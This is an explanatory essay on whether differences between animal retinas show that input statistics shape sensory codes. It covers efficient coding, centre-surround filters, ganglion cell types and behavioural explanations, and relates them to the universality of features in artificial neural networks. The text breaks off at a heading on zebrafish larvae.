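# Differences between animal retinas as evidence that input statistics shape features

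## Retinal codes, network features and the argument that links them

The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue that lines the back of the eye. It converts light into nerve signals, processes them through a few layers of cells and sends the result to the brain along the optic nerve. All vertebrates with working eyes have one, and its layers look much alike in a fish, a mouse and a human. Species differ a great deal in which changes in light excite the output cells, how those cells compare colours, and where on the retina vision is sharpest. Many of these differences correlate with where and how the animals live, and biologists disagree about why.

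The same disagreement bears on artificial neural networks. Researchers studying trained networks keep finding similar features in networks of different design, possibly because those networks learned from similar data. If animals' retinas differ because their surroundings look different, that is a biological precedent for this explanation. The strength of the precedent depends on what causes the retinal differences and whether the same reasoning applies to artificial networks.

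### From light to the optic nerve

*Biophysical Properties of Optogenetic Tools and Their Application for Vision Restoration Approaches* lists five classes of neuron in the mammalian retina. Photoreceptors detect light. Rods work in dim light and cones in daylight, and animals with colour vision usually have two or more types of cone, each most sensitive to a different range of wavelengths. Bipolar cells carry the photoreceptors' signals to the retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, so the brain's visual areas receive only what the ganglion cells transmit. Horizontal cells and amacrine cells form sideways connections and are mostly inhibitory. Horizontal cells act where photoreceptors meet bipolar cells, and amacrine cells act where bipolar cells meet ganglion cells.

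The signal divides at the bipolar cells. Photoreceptors release glutamate, a chemical messenger, in darkness and release less of it in light. When light falls on a cone, all the bipolar cells connected to it therefore receive less glutamate, yet some become more active and others less. *A Window to the Brain*, a 2025 review of vision research, attributes the difference to the receptors on the cells' surfaces. Glutamate inhibits ON bipolar cells and excites OFF bipolar cells, so a drop in glutamate makes ON cells more active and OFF cells less active. Each group drives its own ganglion cells. ON ganglion cells fire when someone switches on a lamp, and OFF ganglion cells fire when the shadow of a hand crosses a page. ON-OFF cells fire briefly at both events.

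These names go back to the 1930s, when Hartline recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. *Image Fusion Method Based on Snake Visual Imaging Mechanism and PCNN*, an engineering paper, recounts that he found ON, OFF and ON-OFF responses, and that each fibre responded only to light in one small area. He called that area the cell's receptive field. The term now covers both the patch of the visual scene and the pattern of light in it that changes the cell's response. When a person looks at a wall clock, one ganglion cell's receptive field might cover only the tip of the minute hand.

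Kuffler, working later with cats, found that the receptive field has two parts, a centre and a surround that oppose each other. A small spot of light on the centre of an ON cell's field makes the cell fire strongly, and a larger spot that spills into the surround makes it fire less. A simple formula captures the behaviour:

R = a·C − b·S

Here R is the response, C is the light on the centre, S is the average light on the surround, and a and b are weights. With illustrative weights of a = 1 and b = 0.8, a spot that fills only the centre gives a response of 1, and a spot that covers both centre and surround gives 0.2. Such a cell therefore responds weakly to a blank sky and much more strongly to the edge of a roof against it. Neighbouring points in most scenes have similar brightness, so the subtraction removes much of what could be predicted from the neighbours. That observation is one starting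 point of efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory neurons carry as much information about natural inputs as their limited resources allow.

Colour opponency is the same sort of subtraction, but between signals from different cone types instead of different places. If a red berry and the green leaf behind it are equally bright, a cell that only adds up light responds the same way to both, while a cell that subtracts the signal of middle-wavelength cones from that of long-wavelength cones responds differently to each.

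Sharpness of vision varies across the retina because sampling density varies, and this variation is called the acuity distribution. At the human fovea, the small region that people direct at whatever they look at, most cones connect to one ON and one OFF bipolar cell, according to *Functional Assessment of Magno, Parvo and Konio-Cellular Pathways*. This preserves the detail that single cones pick up. Further out, ganglion cells pool signals from many cones and lose that detail, so a reader who keeps their eyes fixed on one word cannot make out the words at the far end of the line.

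Ganglion cells also come in types. Cells of one type share the same form, active genes and responses, and together they usually cover the whole retina, so each type sends the brain its own version of the scene. Comparing the retinal codes of two species means comparing their ganglion cell types, the receptive fields and colour opponency of those types, and the acuity distribution.

### Features that recur across networks

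An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the previous layer and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task well. A feature is a property of the input that a unit or a direction in activation space represents. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the units in a layer.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses curve detectors as a worked example. These are units in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and they respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. They come in families, with each member tuned to one orientation. When the researchers generated images to excite a unit as strongly as possible, the images showed curves, and the photographs that excited it most contained curves in the expected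 orientation. The unit also responded to artificial curves near its own orientation, but only weakly, if at all, to straight lines and sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a picture, one unit stopped responding as the next in the family started. They also worked out a curve-detecting procedure from the weights and rebuilt it by hand. Several of these tests come from visual neuroscience, and the artificial curves play roughly the same role as the spots of light Kuffler used to test ganglion cells in cats.

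The same essay contains an early statement of the universality hypothesis, the claim that different networks trained on similar problems learn the same features. It puts the hypothesis as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The essay reports curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in several image networks, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. Some of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of pictures of places, instead of the object pictures of ImageNet. The essay calls this evidence "anecdotal". It also warns that a high correlation between units in two networks does not prove that the units represent the same thing, since a detector for fur texture and a detector for a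 dog's body, for example, will often be active together.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. In the weak version, networks arrive at the same procedures or recurring patterns of computation, possibly in different internal forms. In the strong version, their internal representations converge on one shared form. The survey finds more support for the weak version because recent studies have found the usual evidence for the strong one fragile. That evidence consists of representational similarity scores, which measure how alike two systems' internal responses to the same inputs are.

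If two networks share a feature, the cause could be their inputs, their objective or their architecture. Photographs are full of curved outlines, so a network trained on them may learn to detect curves whatever its design. Representing curves also helps a network tell a cup from a box, and a network with a different objective might not represent them. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which favours detectors for small local patterns. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the learning rule as a fourth ingredient, but describes it as gradient-based across deep learning in general, so it seldom distinguishes one network from another.

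The evidence in *Zoom In* does not settle which cause is at work. The networks it names differ in depth and wiring, but all are convolutional image classifiers trained on photographs that people took. Simon and colleagues lean towards the inputs, writing that recent evidence "suggests" that shared representations may originate in structure shared by the data. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) respond to universality in general with an argument from animals. They argue that systems come to resemble each other to the extent that they develop under overlapping constraints, including data, objectives, architecture and sense organs. The resemblance among today's networks may then be weak evidence about networks in general, because researchers have drawn nearly all of them from a narrow, human-centred range of possibilities.

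### The argument and the comparisons it needs

The case for using retinas as a precedent runs in four steps.

1. Vertebrate retinas share a plan. Photoreceptors drive bipolar cells, bipolar cells drive ganglion cells, and horizontal and amacrine cells modify the signals on the way.
2. Within that plan, retinas differ where visual environments differ.
3. So the inputs that a retina receives shape its code.
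4. So, where artificial networks share features, their shared training data may be the explanation, even if their architectures differ.

Neither inference is secure as it stands. Animals that live in different light usually also eat different food, flee different predators and descend from different ancestors, so a match between retina and environment does not by itself show that the inputs shaped the retina. The inference from retinas to networks has a different weakness. Retinas can at best show that changing the inputs changes the code while the structure stays much the same. The claim about networks is that the features stay the same because the inputs do, even when the structure changes. Either can be true without the other. Even if changing the inputs changes the code, two networks with different structures may still learn different features from the same inputs.

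A table with two rows and two columns separates these comparisons. We assume here that both systems have the same objective or, for animals, the same behavioural needs. If those differ too, they could also explain every mismatch in the table.

| | Same structure | Different structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Same inputs** | A match is expected and says nothing about its cause. A mismatch points to chance, such as different random starting weights. | A match shows that this difference in structure does not matter for the feature, and is what an explanation from shared inputs predicts. A mismatch shows that structure matters. |
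| **Different inputs** | A mismatch shows that inputs matter. A match shows that this difference in inputs does not matter, and suggests that structure fixes the feature. | A match points to something still in common, such as the objective or a regularity present in both sets of inputs. A mismatch could come from either difference. |

The retinal argument compares similar systems that receive different inputs (the lower left cell), and the nearest natural case is closely related animals in different surroundings. The claim about networks requires evidence from different systems that receive similar inputs (the upper right cell). Distantly related animals that live side by side provide such evidence. Bosch and colleagues note that species which evolved in overlapping environments still represent the world differently, and conclude that environmental statistics cannot be the only constraint.

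Sharing a habitat does not give two animals the same visual inputs. A bee's eye is sensitive to ultraviolet light but not to red, so a bee and a person in the same meadow receive different signals from the same flowers. Their inputs also differ because their eyes are at different heights and they move differently. With networks, an experimenter can control the training images. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), for instance, includes 64 networks of varied architecture trained on the same images, and seven networks with the same architecture and objective trained on different image collections.

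### Three timescales and three explanations

Step 3 of the argument does not specify how inputs shape a retina. They can do so on three timescales, through different mechanisms.

Over evolutionary time, animals whose eyes suit their surroundings leave more offspring, and the genes that build those eyes spread. Visual inputs shape eyes through selection only by affecting survival and reproduction. A regularity in the scene that affects neither has no influence through selection, however common it is. This makes the effects of inputs and behavioural needs hard to separate over evolutionary time.

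During development, the light that reaches a young animal's eye can affect which connections form and which persist. This requires no selection among animals, so two genetically identical animals raised in different light could end up with different retinas.

Adaptation takes seconds or minutes and is reversible. A person who walks from a sunny street into a cinema sees almost nothing at first and then makes out the seats, partly because the retina adjusts its sensitivity to the new light level. The cells and most of their connections stay the same.

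The timescales matter when interpreting the evidence because a measured difference between two species could arise on any of them. Suppose a physiologist records from a nocturnal animal in dim light and a daytime animal in bright light, and finds that their ganglion cells have different surrounds. Recording from both at the same light level would show whether adaptation explains the difference, and raising both in the same light would test whether development does. Any remaining difference would be inherited, and what caused it to evolve would still need to be explained.

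Biologists have three broad explanations to offer for such differences:

- Input statistics: retinas differ because the light that reaches them has different regularities (of contrast, correlation and brightness), and each retina's code suits the regularities it meets.
- Behavioural needs: retinas differ because animals must find, catch, avoid or court different things, and each retina favours the signals on which its owner acts.
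- Inherited structure: retinas differ, or stay alike, because each lineage builds its eyes from the cell types and circuits of its ancestors, some of which have persisted across very distant relatives.

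## The case that input statistics shape the code

Efficient coding began as an answer to a question about the purpose of sensory processing. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) compared studying the senses to studying a bird's wing. An anatomist who did not know that a wing holds the bird up by driving air downwards would gain little from examining it more closely. Barlow wanted an equally short account of the most important operation at a sensory relay, where one set of nerve cells passes its signals to the next. Later researchers took from his chapter the idea that relays reduce redundancy by removing what is predictable from the rest of the signal. If this is right, a biologist who knows the statistics of an animal's surroundings should be able to predict much of its retinal code before recording from any cells.

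### Two kinds of redundancy

Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, turns the idea into a quantity. A message carries more information the less probable it is, and the average over all messages is the information the source actually sends. The capacity is what the same symbols could carry if the source used all of them equally often and independently of each other. Redundancy is the unused share:

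redundancy = 1 − (information sent / capacity)

Written English is a familiar example of redundancy. With 26 letters and a blank, each character could carry up to 4.76 bits. Because some letters, such as E, are much more common than others, such as Z, the average is at most 4.03 bits. Letters also depend on their neighbours (H often follows T, but Q almost never does), and an estimate that allows for this gives about 1.4 bits. English is therefore about 70% redundant, with about 15 percentage points due to unequal use of the letters and about 55 due to dependence between them. Natural images are even more redundant, mostly because neighbouring points in a scene tend to look alike. Television engineers in the 1950s estimated their redundancy at more than 90%.

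Removing this redundancy could help an animal because its neurons have a narrow range of responses and the route to the brain is narrow too. About 100 million photoreceptors feed about one million ganglion cells (Virgili and Marre, 2025, *Retinal processing of natural scenes*). Atick, crediting Barlow, argues that removing redundancy would also help with learning. To notice that two events go together, an animal needs to know how often they would coincide by chance. If the elements of its code are independent, it can calculate this by multiplying how often each event occurs. For example, two events that each occur a tenth of the time should coincide a hundredth of the time. If the elements are correlated, the animal would have to store a separate number for every combination.

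Redundancy from unequal use leads to a prediction about the response curve of a single cell in the eye, and redundancy from dependence between neighbours leads to one about the shape of the receptive field.

### The response curve of a single cell

The fly's compound eye contains large monopolar cells, interneurons that respond to contrast, which is the difference between the light at a point and the local average, divided by that average. A contrast of −1 is complete darkness and 0 is the local average. A monopolar cell has a limited number of distinguishable responses. If it is too sensitive, moderate contrasts already drive it to its limit, so stronger ones produce the same response. If it is not sensitive enough, most contrasts produce nearly the same weak response.

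The best compromise follows from requiring the cell to use all its responses equally often. Let P(c) be the probability density of contrast c in the habitat, and let the response r rise from 0 to a maximum r_max as contrast increases. Contrasts within a narrow band dc produce responses within a narrow band dr, and both bands must occur equally often:

P(c)·dc = Q(r)·dr

Here Q(r) is the probability density of the response. Equal use means that Q is the same for every response, and because probabilities add up to one, Q must be 1/r_max. So dr/dc = r_max·P(c), and adding up from the darkest contrast gives

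r(c) = r_max × (the share of contrasts in the habitat that are lower than c)

That share is the cumulative distribution of contrasts. The curve is steepest at the commonest contrasts, so the cell separates those most finely.

Two invented habitats illustrate this: a misty marsh, where most contrasts are weak, and a sunlit wood, where all contrasts are equally common. The response columns give the ideal response at the upper end of each contrast band, as a percentage of the maximum.

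| Contrast band | Marsh: share of contrasts | Marsh: response | Wood: share of contrasts | Wood: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 to −0.6 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| −0.6 to −0.2 | 20% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| −0.2 to +0.2 | 50% | 75% | 20% | 60% |
| +0.2 to +0.6 | 20% | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| +0.6 to +1.0 | 5% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

The ideal marsh cell uses half its response range for the middle band, and the ideal wood cell uses a fifth. Suppose each cell has five distinguishable responses. In its own habitat, either cell uses all five equally and sends log₂5, or 2.32 bits, per contrast. A wood cell moved to the marsh would give its middle response half the time and each of its two extreme responses 5% of the time. It would send 1.86 bits per contrast, a fifth less than in the wood, although the cell itself had not changed.

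Laughlin (1981) tested the prediction in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*. He measured contrasts along horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, then recorded how the monopolar cells of light-adapted blowflies responded to sudden increases or decreases in light from a steady background. The average responses lay close to the cumulative distribution of the measured contrasts. This is unusually strong evidence for a theory of this kind because the scene measurements fix the whole shape of the predicted curve, leaving only its maximum height to adjust.

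The result also has limits. Using all response levels equally is optimal when the noise is the same size at every level, as *Information Maximization in Single Neurons* states, and Atick applies the argument only to bright light, where noise matters little. Laughlin's evidence comes from a fly's eye, not a vertebrate retina. He compared one kind of fly with one set of scenes, so he showed that a code matches its inputs but not that the code changes when the inputs do. We also can't tell from the match whether the curve arose through evolution, development or adaptation.

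### The whitening filter

The larger share of redundancy comes from dependence between neighbouring points. To calculate how a retina should remove it, theorists describe an image as a sum of striped patterns of different widths. A pattern's spatial frequency f is its number of cycles per degree of the visual field, and its power measures how strongly it contributes to the image. Field measured natural scenes in the 1980s and found that power falls roughly as 1/f², so a pattern with stripes ten times narrower has about a hundredth of the power. Coarse variation, such as a bright sky above dark ground, dominates most scenes.

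Atick treats the retina as a linear filter that multiplies each pattern by a gain K(f). The output power at frequency f is then K(f)²/f². He looks for the gain that makes the outputs as independent as possible without losing information. For signals with a Gaussian distribution, this amounts to making the following quantity as small as possible:

E = ∫ K(f)²/f² df − ρ ∫ log K(f)² df

The first term is the total output power. The second penalises the loss of information, because it grows without limit as the gain at any frequency approaches zero. ρ sets the weight of that penalty. The solution takes three steps.

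1. Each frequency contributes separately, so the best gain at one frequency does not depend on the others. Setting the derivative with respect to K² to zero gives 1/f² − ρ/K² = 0.
2. Rearranging gives K² = ρf², so K(f) = √ρ·f. The gain should rise in proportion to frequency.
3. The output power is then ρf² × 1/f² = ρ, the same at every frequency.

A signal with equal power at all frequencies is called white, and its values at different points are uncorrelated. Removing the correlations between points is therefore the same as flattening the power spectrum.

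A centre-surround receptive field approximates this operation. With the weights used earlier (1 for the centre and 0.8 for the surround), very wide stripes put the same light on both parts, and the gain is only 0.2. With narrower stripes, the surround covers both light and dark stripes, so its contribution averages out, while the centre still lies within one stripe. The gain then approaches 1. The gain therefore rises with frequency until the stripes are too narrow for the centre to resolve.

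Atick tested the prediction using two published sets of measurements of sensitivity to striped patterns in bright light, multiplying each by 1/f to obtain the output for a natural scene. Both outputs were flat, as whitening requires, from low frequencies up to the frequency where sensitivity peaks. Above that frequency, the measured filters departed from the noiseless prediction.

Virgili and Marre point out that most natural scenes seem to share the 1/f² spectrum. A regularity common to forest and grassland can explain why centre-surround receptive fields are so widespread, but not why the receptive fields of two species differ. Explaining the differences requires something that varies between habitats, and the amount of light is an obvious candidate.

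### Noise, dim light and animals of the night

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a photoreceptor in a given moment fluctuates at random. This photon noise has about the same power at all spatial frequencies, while the signal's power falls as frequency rises, so the noise exceeds the signal at high frequencies. A filter whose gain kept rising with spatial frequency would give the most amplification to the frequencies where noise exceeds the signal.

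Atick therefore adds a stage before whitening. A low-pass filter M(f), which passes coarse patterns and blocks fine ones, removes frequencies dominated by noise and also accounts for the blur of the eye's optics. If I is the average light level, the signal power is I²/f² and the photon noise power is n·I, where n is a constant. Noise added later, at the connections between cells, has a power of 1 in suitable units. Minimising the same quantity as before gives the complete filter:

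K(f) = √ρ·M(f) / √( M(f)²·(I²/f² + n·I) + 1 )

At low frequencies the signal term dominates the denominator, M cancels, and K rises in proportion to f. At high frequencies the signal term disappears, and K falls as M falls. The result is a band-pass filter, which favours middle frequencies and suppresses coarser and finer patterns.

Whitening stops helping at the frequency where signal and noise are equal, which depends on the light level. They are equal when I²/f² = n·I, so f = √(I/n). If this frequency is 10 cycles per degree in daylight, it is 1 cycle per degree in light a hundred times dimmer and 0.1 in light ten thousand times dimmer. A pattern at 0.1 cycles per degree repeats about once per fist-width at arm's length. At that light level, subtracting the surround helps with hardly any patterns, and the best filter is low-pass, so the cell should average neighbouring points instead of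 comparing them.

Measurements in cats and macaques show this change, with sensitivity going from band-pass in bright light to low-pass as experimenters reduce the light in tenfold steps. Atick also compared the formula with human contrast sensitivity at a range of light levels and found reasonable agreement. He first had to choose values for several constants, so his term "parameter-free prediction" is too generous. But he used the same values at every light level, so the way the curves change as the light falls is a genuine prediction. The formula also predicts that contrast sensitivity does not depend on the light level at low frequencies and grows as the square root of the light level at high frequencies. Experiments had already found both relationships.

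The theory predicts the filter of the whole population of cells, not necessarily that of any one cell. The best frequency shifts more with light level in tests of whole observers than in recordings from single cells, and Atick's predictions fit the results from observers better.

The theory suggests that animals active in dim light should have ganglion cells that pool over larger areas and subtract less of the surround, while animals active in daylight should have sharp, strong surrounds. Młynarski (2025) describes the same trend in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, where the optimal surround spreads out to average over photoreceptor noise when that noise is high. He cites mouse recordings in which cells differ in this way even within one retina, depending on whether they view the sky or the ground.

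The cat, macaque and human data, however, show adaptation within each retina and do not compare nocturnal species with diurnal ones. If every retina could adjust fully to the current light, the theory would predict no inherited difference. It predicts one only if adjustment is limited or has drawbacks, so that selection favours a retina suited to the light in which the animal usually lives. The prediction also depends on how many photons reach the receptors, not on when the animal is active. A nocturnal animal with a large pupil has less noise in its signals than the darkness of its habitat would suggest.

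### Why there would be several cell types

A single filter does not explain why retinas contain many ganglion cell types. In *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding of natural movies*, Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues (2018) looked for the reason in the statistics of moving images. They approximated natural movies by a power spectrum that falls as 1/(k²ω²), where k is the spatial frequency and ω is the temporal frequency, or speed of flicker. In such a spectrum, fine patterns, such as tree bark, have appreciable power only if they change slowly, and fast changes, such as a passing shadow, only if they are coarse.

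The model retina encodes the movie with linear filters, and a decoder then reconstructs the input as accurately as possible. The best-scoring filters allow an accurate reconstruction with little firing. A simple example with two photoreceptors shows why two cell types can need less firing than one. Suppose both photoreceptor signals have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

- With one type, each ganglion cell copies one photoreceptor. The typical size of each response is 1, so the total is 2.
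- With two types, one cell transmits the sum of the two signals and the other the difference, each divided by √2. The variances are 1.8 and 0.2, and the typical sizes are √1.8 = 1.34 and √0.2 = 0.45. The total is 1.79.

The decoder can reconstruct the inputs equally well in both cases, but the second scheme needs about a tenth less firing. If the penalty on firing grew with the square of the response, it would be exactly 2 for both schemes. Ocko and colleagues prove that, in general, several types are worth having only if the penalty grows less steeply than the square. They chose a penalty proportional to firing, partly because measurements of energy use support it and partly because they already knew that retinas contain several types. The model therefore does not independently predict that types exist.

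When the researchers optimised two cell types together, one consisted of a few cells with large receptive fields and fast responses, and the other of many cells with small receptive fields and slow responses. These match parasol and midget cells, the two main kinds of ganglion cell in primates, including the higher sensitivity of parasol cells. Midget cells make up about 52% of primate ganglion cells and parasol cells about 16%. The best pair of types needed 33% less firing than the best single type to reach the same accuracy. A second, nonlinear model, in which firing rates could not fall below zero, divided each of the two types into ON and OFF cells. However, the researchers had fixed the number of types at four and arranged them in equal pairs in advance.

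The researchers also chose the firing budget so that midget cells made up 93% of the total, as they do in part of the primate retina, which makes that figure an input to the model. But both the proportion of midget cells and the density of cells fall from the centre of the retina to its edge. After the researchers adjusted a single constant for the units of density, the model predicted how the proportion changes with density, and its predictions agreed closely with estimates from the human retina. A fit over a large range of densities is less likely to be luck than a match to one percentage.

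The same model does not match the mouse retina well. The most common ganglion cell type in the mouse, W3, responds to small features of the scene and probably helps detect predators overhead. Ocko and colleagues suggest that small animals may have evolved retinas that detect such cues, while larger animals evolved retinas that encode the scene faithfully. This is plausible, but it attributes the difference to the retinas' objectives rather than to input statistics.

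### How the types fit together

Cells of one type form a mosaic, a nearly regular grid. The ON cells form one grid and the OFF cells another. The cell centres in the two grids could coincide, lie as far apart as possible, or be unrelated. In *Scene statistics and noise determine the relative arrangement of receptive field mosaics*, Jun, Field and Pearson (2021) asked which arrangement carries the most information about natural images.

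They trained a model with 100 output units on small patches of photographs. Training maximised the information in the units' firing rates while holding each unit's average rate fixed. The model included input noise, corresponding to fluctuations in the photoreceptors, and output noise, corresponding to fluctuations in firing. Units with ON and OFF receptive fields emerged without being specified in advance, and each kind formed its own grid. As output noise increased, the two grids switched abruptly from aligned, with ON and OFF centres close together, to anti-aligned, with each centre in a gap of the other grid.

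The best arrangement of the two grids depends on the cells' thresholds, the signal strength at which they begin to fire. Noisy cells work best when they fire only for strong signals, so their optimal thresholds are high. With high thresholds, an ON cell and a nearby OFF cell are hardly ever active at once, so they seldom repeat each other's information, and the two grids can sample different places without adding redundancy. When thresholds are low, ON and OFF cells that are slightly apart are often active together, and only exact alignment avoids the overlap.

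Jun and colleagues then changed the training images while holding the model's structure and objective constant, which no comparison of wild animals can do. Some image patches are outliers, either almost uniformly black or white or crossed by an edge of very high contrast. Removing the outliers from the training set raised the noise level needed for anti-alignment to appear, and adding more lowered it. In a model of this kind, then, the images affect how the cells are arranged. Testing whether the same is true of a living retina would require animals whose scenes contain different numbers of outliers.

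In real retinas, ON and OFF cells that encode similar features are anti-aligned. The same group had measured this before they built the model, so the model explains the finding but did not predict it. The advantage is also small. In their earlier work, anti-alignment raised the information by about 4%, compared with about 20% for having a surround at all. The arrangement in the model also depends mainly on output noise, which is a property of the cells and not the scenes, so it can't be attributed to input statistics alone.

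When Jun and colleagues trained their model on artificial images that had the same correlations between pairs of points as natural scenes but no other structure, centre-surround receptive fields did not form. This complicates the whitening account, because Atick's derivation uses only those correlations. However, Atick assumed that the filter was linear and that every cell had the same receptive field in a different place, whereas Jun and colleagues used a nonlinear response and let the receptive fields vary freely. Two efficient-coding models can therefore produce similar receptive fields that depend on different statistics of the scene.

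OFF cells usually outnumber ON cells. Ratliff and colleagues (2010), whose work Młynarski summarises, proposed that this reflects an excess of darkness in natural scenes, where the light at a point is more often below the local average than above it. The reasoning resembles Laughlin's. If 60% of contrasts in some habitat were dark and the retina had a fixed number of equally capable cells, giving half of them to bright contrasts would leave those cells underused. The model of Ocko and colleagues is consistent with this. It used images with no excess of darkness, and it performed worse when the numbers of ON and OFF cells were slightly unequal. Ratliff's proposal also implies that species whose habitats have a smaller excess of darkness should have a smaller surplus of OFF cells.

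Research on hearing shows the effect of inputs more clearly. In *Efficient auditory coding*, Smith and Lewicki (2006) applied one learning rule to different sets of sounds and obtained different filters. Because the rule stayed the same, the difference came from the sounds. Like the results with altered image sets, this shows that changing the inputs is enough to change the code a learning system produces. It does not show whether inputs produced the differences between the ears, or the eyes, of actual species.

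### Whether the theory can fit anything

Critics can reasonably ask what efficient coding rules out, because with enough free choices a theorist could describe almost any retina as optimal for something. Virgili and Marre list four things that every version of the theory must specify: what the retina maximises, what limits it, what the natural inputs are like, and what form the cells' responses can take. The choices in the examples above include a cost function selected partly because it allows several cell types, a firing budget set to reproduce a known percentage, and noise levels that can produce either of two opposite arrangements. When the mouse retina did not fit, theorists proposed a different purpose for it.

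Adding realism makes the problem worse, because real ganglion cells respond to natural scenes in strongly nonlinear ways, and a model that includes this has many more parameters. Virgili and Marre warn that such a model may have several optimal solutions, and that the real retina may not be among them. The inputs are uncertain too, because photographs taken at human height do not show what a mouse or a fish sees. The noise level also depends partly on how noise is defined. If noise includes everything in the scene that is irrelevant to a task, a retina in full daylight can count as working in high noise, and a theorist can apply the low-light solution to it.

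Virgili and Marre also suggest that the theory might succeed for a different reason than its proponents intend. A cell type that serves many behaviours needs to transmit a bit of everything, and maximising information approximates this well. Midget and parasol cells may fit the theory for this reason. On this account, the code does match the scene, but selection favoured performance on many tasks at once rather than information transmission itself.

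The objection that the theory has too much freedom applies to many individual models, but not to the theory as a whole. Młynarski's review describes the theory as a search for the cell properties that maximise a utility function, averaged over the inputs and noise that the cells encounter. Two cells can then differ because they have different utilities, because they encounter different inputs or noise, or because they belong to a population that divides the work among its members. Differences in inputs and noise are both statistical explanations, but only differences in inputs bear on the claim that scenes shape the retina. Anyone who makes that claim must therefore hold the utility and the cells' own limitations fixed across animals, which removes most of the freedom that critics object to.

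A result counts as a real prediction of the input-statistics explanation if it meets three conditions:

- The researchers measure the inputs and the noise independently, from the animal's own viewpoint, and do not adjust them to fit its retina.
- They choose the objective and the constraints before they look at the case being tested, and keep them the same for every species in the comparison.
- The theory then gives the direction of a difference, and preferably its size, so that some possible measurement would contradict it.

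Laughlin's curve comes closest, because a measured distribution determined its entire shape, although he tested only one animal. Atick's family of curves largely meets the second condition, since he fixed the constants and varied only the light, but it concerns changes within a species. The model of the midget-to-parasol ratio predicts how the ratio changes across one retina, using a single fitted constant. The explanations for the number of cell types and the anti-alignment of mosaics account for facts that were already known, so they are weaker evidence.

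None of these results compares species by the same rule, as the claim about animals in different habitats requires. Laughlin's method could test that claim. A researcher would record the contrasts that two related fly species meet in their habitats, calculate a response curve from each set, and raise both species in the same light before recording from them. If each species' measured curve still followed the contrasts of its own habitat, differences in inputs would have predicted an inherited difference in the code. If the measured curves were the same, or if each fitted the other species' habitat better, researchers should not rescue the explanation by adjusting its assumptions about noise or energy use.

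## The case that behavioural needs shape the code

The behavioural explanation holds that retinas favour the signals animals act on, even when those signals make up a tiny part of the scene. Animals survive and breed by finding food and mates and escaping predators, and most of the light that reaches their eyes has no bearing on these tasks. Efficient coding, in the forms described so far, instead treats all information about a scene as equally valuable.

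### The frog's small dark objects

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. They looked for the stimulus that made each fibre fire most, then worked out which aspect of it the response depended on. For most fibres, the local pattern of light mattered more than its intensity. They sorted the fibres into four types by what they responded to: stationary edges, small dark objects with a curved outline, moving edges, and dimming.

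The second type attracted the most attention. A fibre of this type did not respond when the researchers moved a large colour photograph of grass and flowers across its receptive field. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the stationary photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They wrote that they were tempted to call these cells "bug perceivers".

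This fits the way a frog lives. It hunts on land by sight and escapes its enemies mainly by seeing them, but it has no fovea and its eyes do not follow prey, as Lettvin and colleagues note. It therefore cannot turn a sharper part of its eye towards a speck to check whether it is food. Virgili and Marre describe the Lettvin study as matching four cell types to four visually driven behaviours. The study helped establish the idea of labelled lines, in which each ganglion cell type extracts one feature and serves one behaviour.

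The photograph test is the strongest evidence. The moving photograph contained far more contrast and detail than the fly-sized object, so a cell that only subtracted its surround from its centre should have responded to the passing edges. The link to hunting is weaker, because the recordings show which stimuli excite the fibres, but not that the frog's brain uses those fibres to direct its strikes.

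### Rare signals can be worth more than common ones

The most frequent events are not always the most useful to detect. Suppose a small animal has room for one more ganglion cell type, which could signal either whether a hawk is overhead or whether a cloud covers the sun. A hawk is overhead in one moment out of 10,000, and a cloud covers the sun in half of all moments.

The average information in a yes-or-no signal depends only on how often the answer is yes. The cloud signal carries 1 bit per moment, while the hawk signal carries about 0.0015 bits because the answer is almost always no. Seeing a hawk is very informative, but it happens too rarely to raise the average much. A code that maximised information would therefore represent the cloud, which provides nearly 700 times as much information on average.

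If missing a hawk reduces an animal's future offspring by 10,000 units, an animal that cannot see hawks loses 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 unit per moment on average. If misjudging the cloud reduces future offspring by 0.01 units and the animal guesses wrongly half the time, it loses 0.005 units per moment. The hawk signal is therefore worth 200 times as much to the animal as the cloud signal, although it carries far less information.

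The example assumes that the main limit on the retina is its number of cells. If the main limit were energy, a retina that maximises information might include the hawk detector, since a cell that fires once in 10,000 moments uses little energy. So a signal's rarity alone does not show that an efficient code would leave it out. Virgili and Marre claim, more cautiously, that devoting extra resources to rare but critical events may benefit an animal even when doing so departs from strict statistical efficiency.

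Baden, Euler and Berens (2020) apply this kind of reasoning to comparisons between species in *Understanding the Retinal Basis of Vision Across Species*. They accept that efficient coding explains basic features of retinal organisation, but argue that it cannot explain the full diversity within and between species. For example, Virgili and Marre cite counts of at least 32 functional types of ganglion cell in the mouse and 23 to 32 in the macaque, far more than efficient-coding models have produced. Baden, Euler and Berens therefore argue that biologists should relate each retina quantitatively to its owner's natural environment and behavioural requirements.

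Such comparisons also need the right units. Some ganglion cells respond to movement in one direction and prefer a particular speed. This speed differs between mice and rabbits, whose eyes differ in size, when it is measured in distance across the retina, but it is about the same in degrees of the visual field. Despite the apparent difference between the retinas, these cells respond to the same movement in the outside world.

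### Zebrafish larvae and ultraviolet prey

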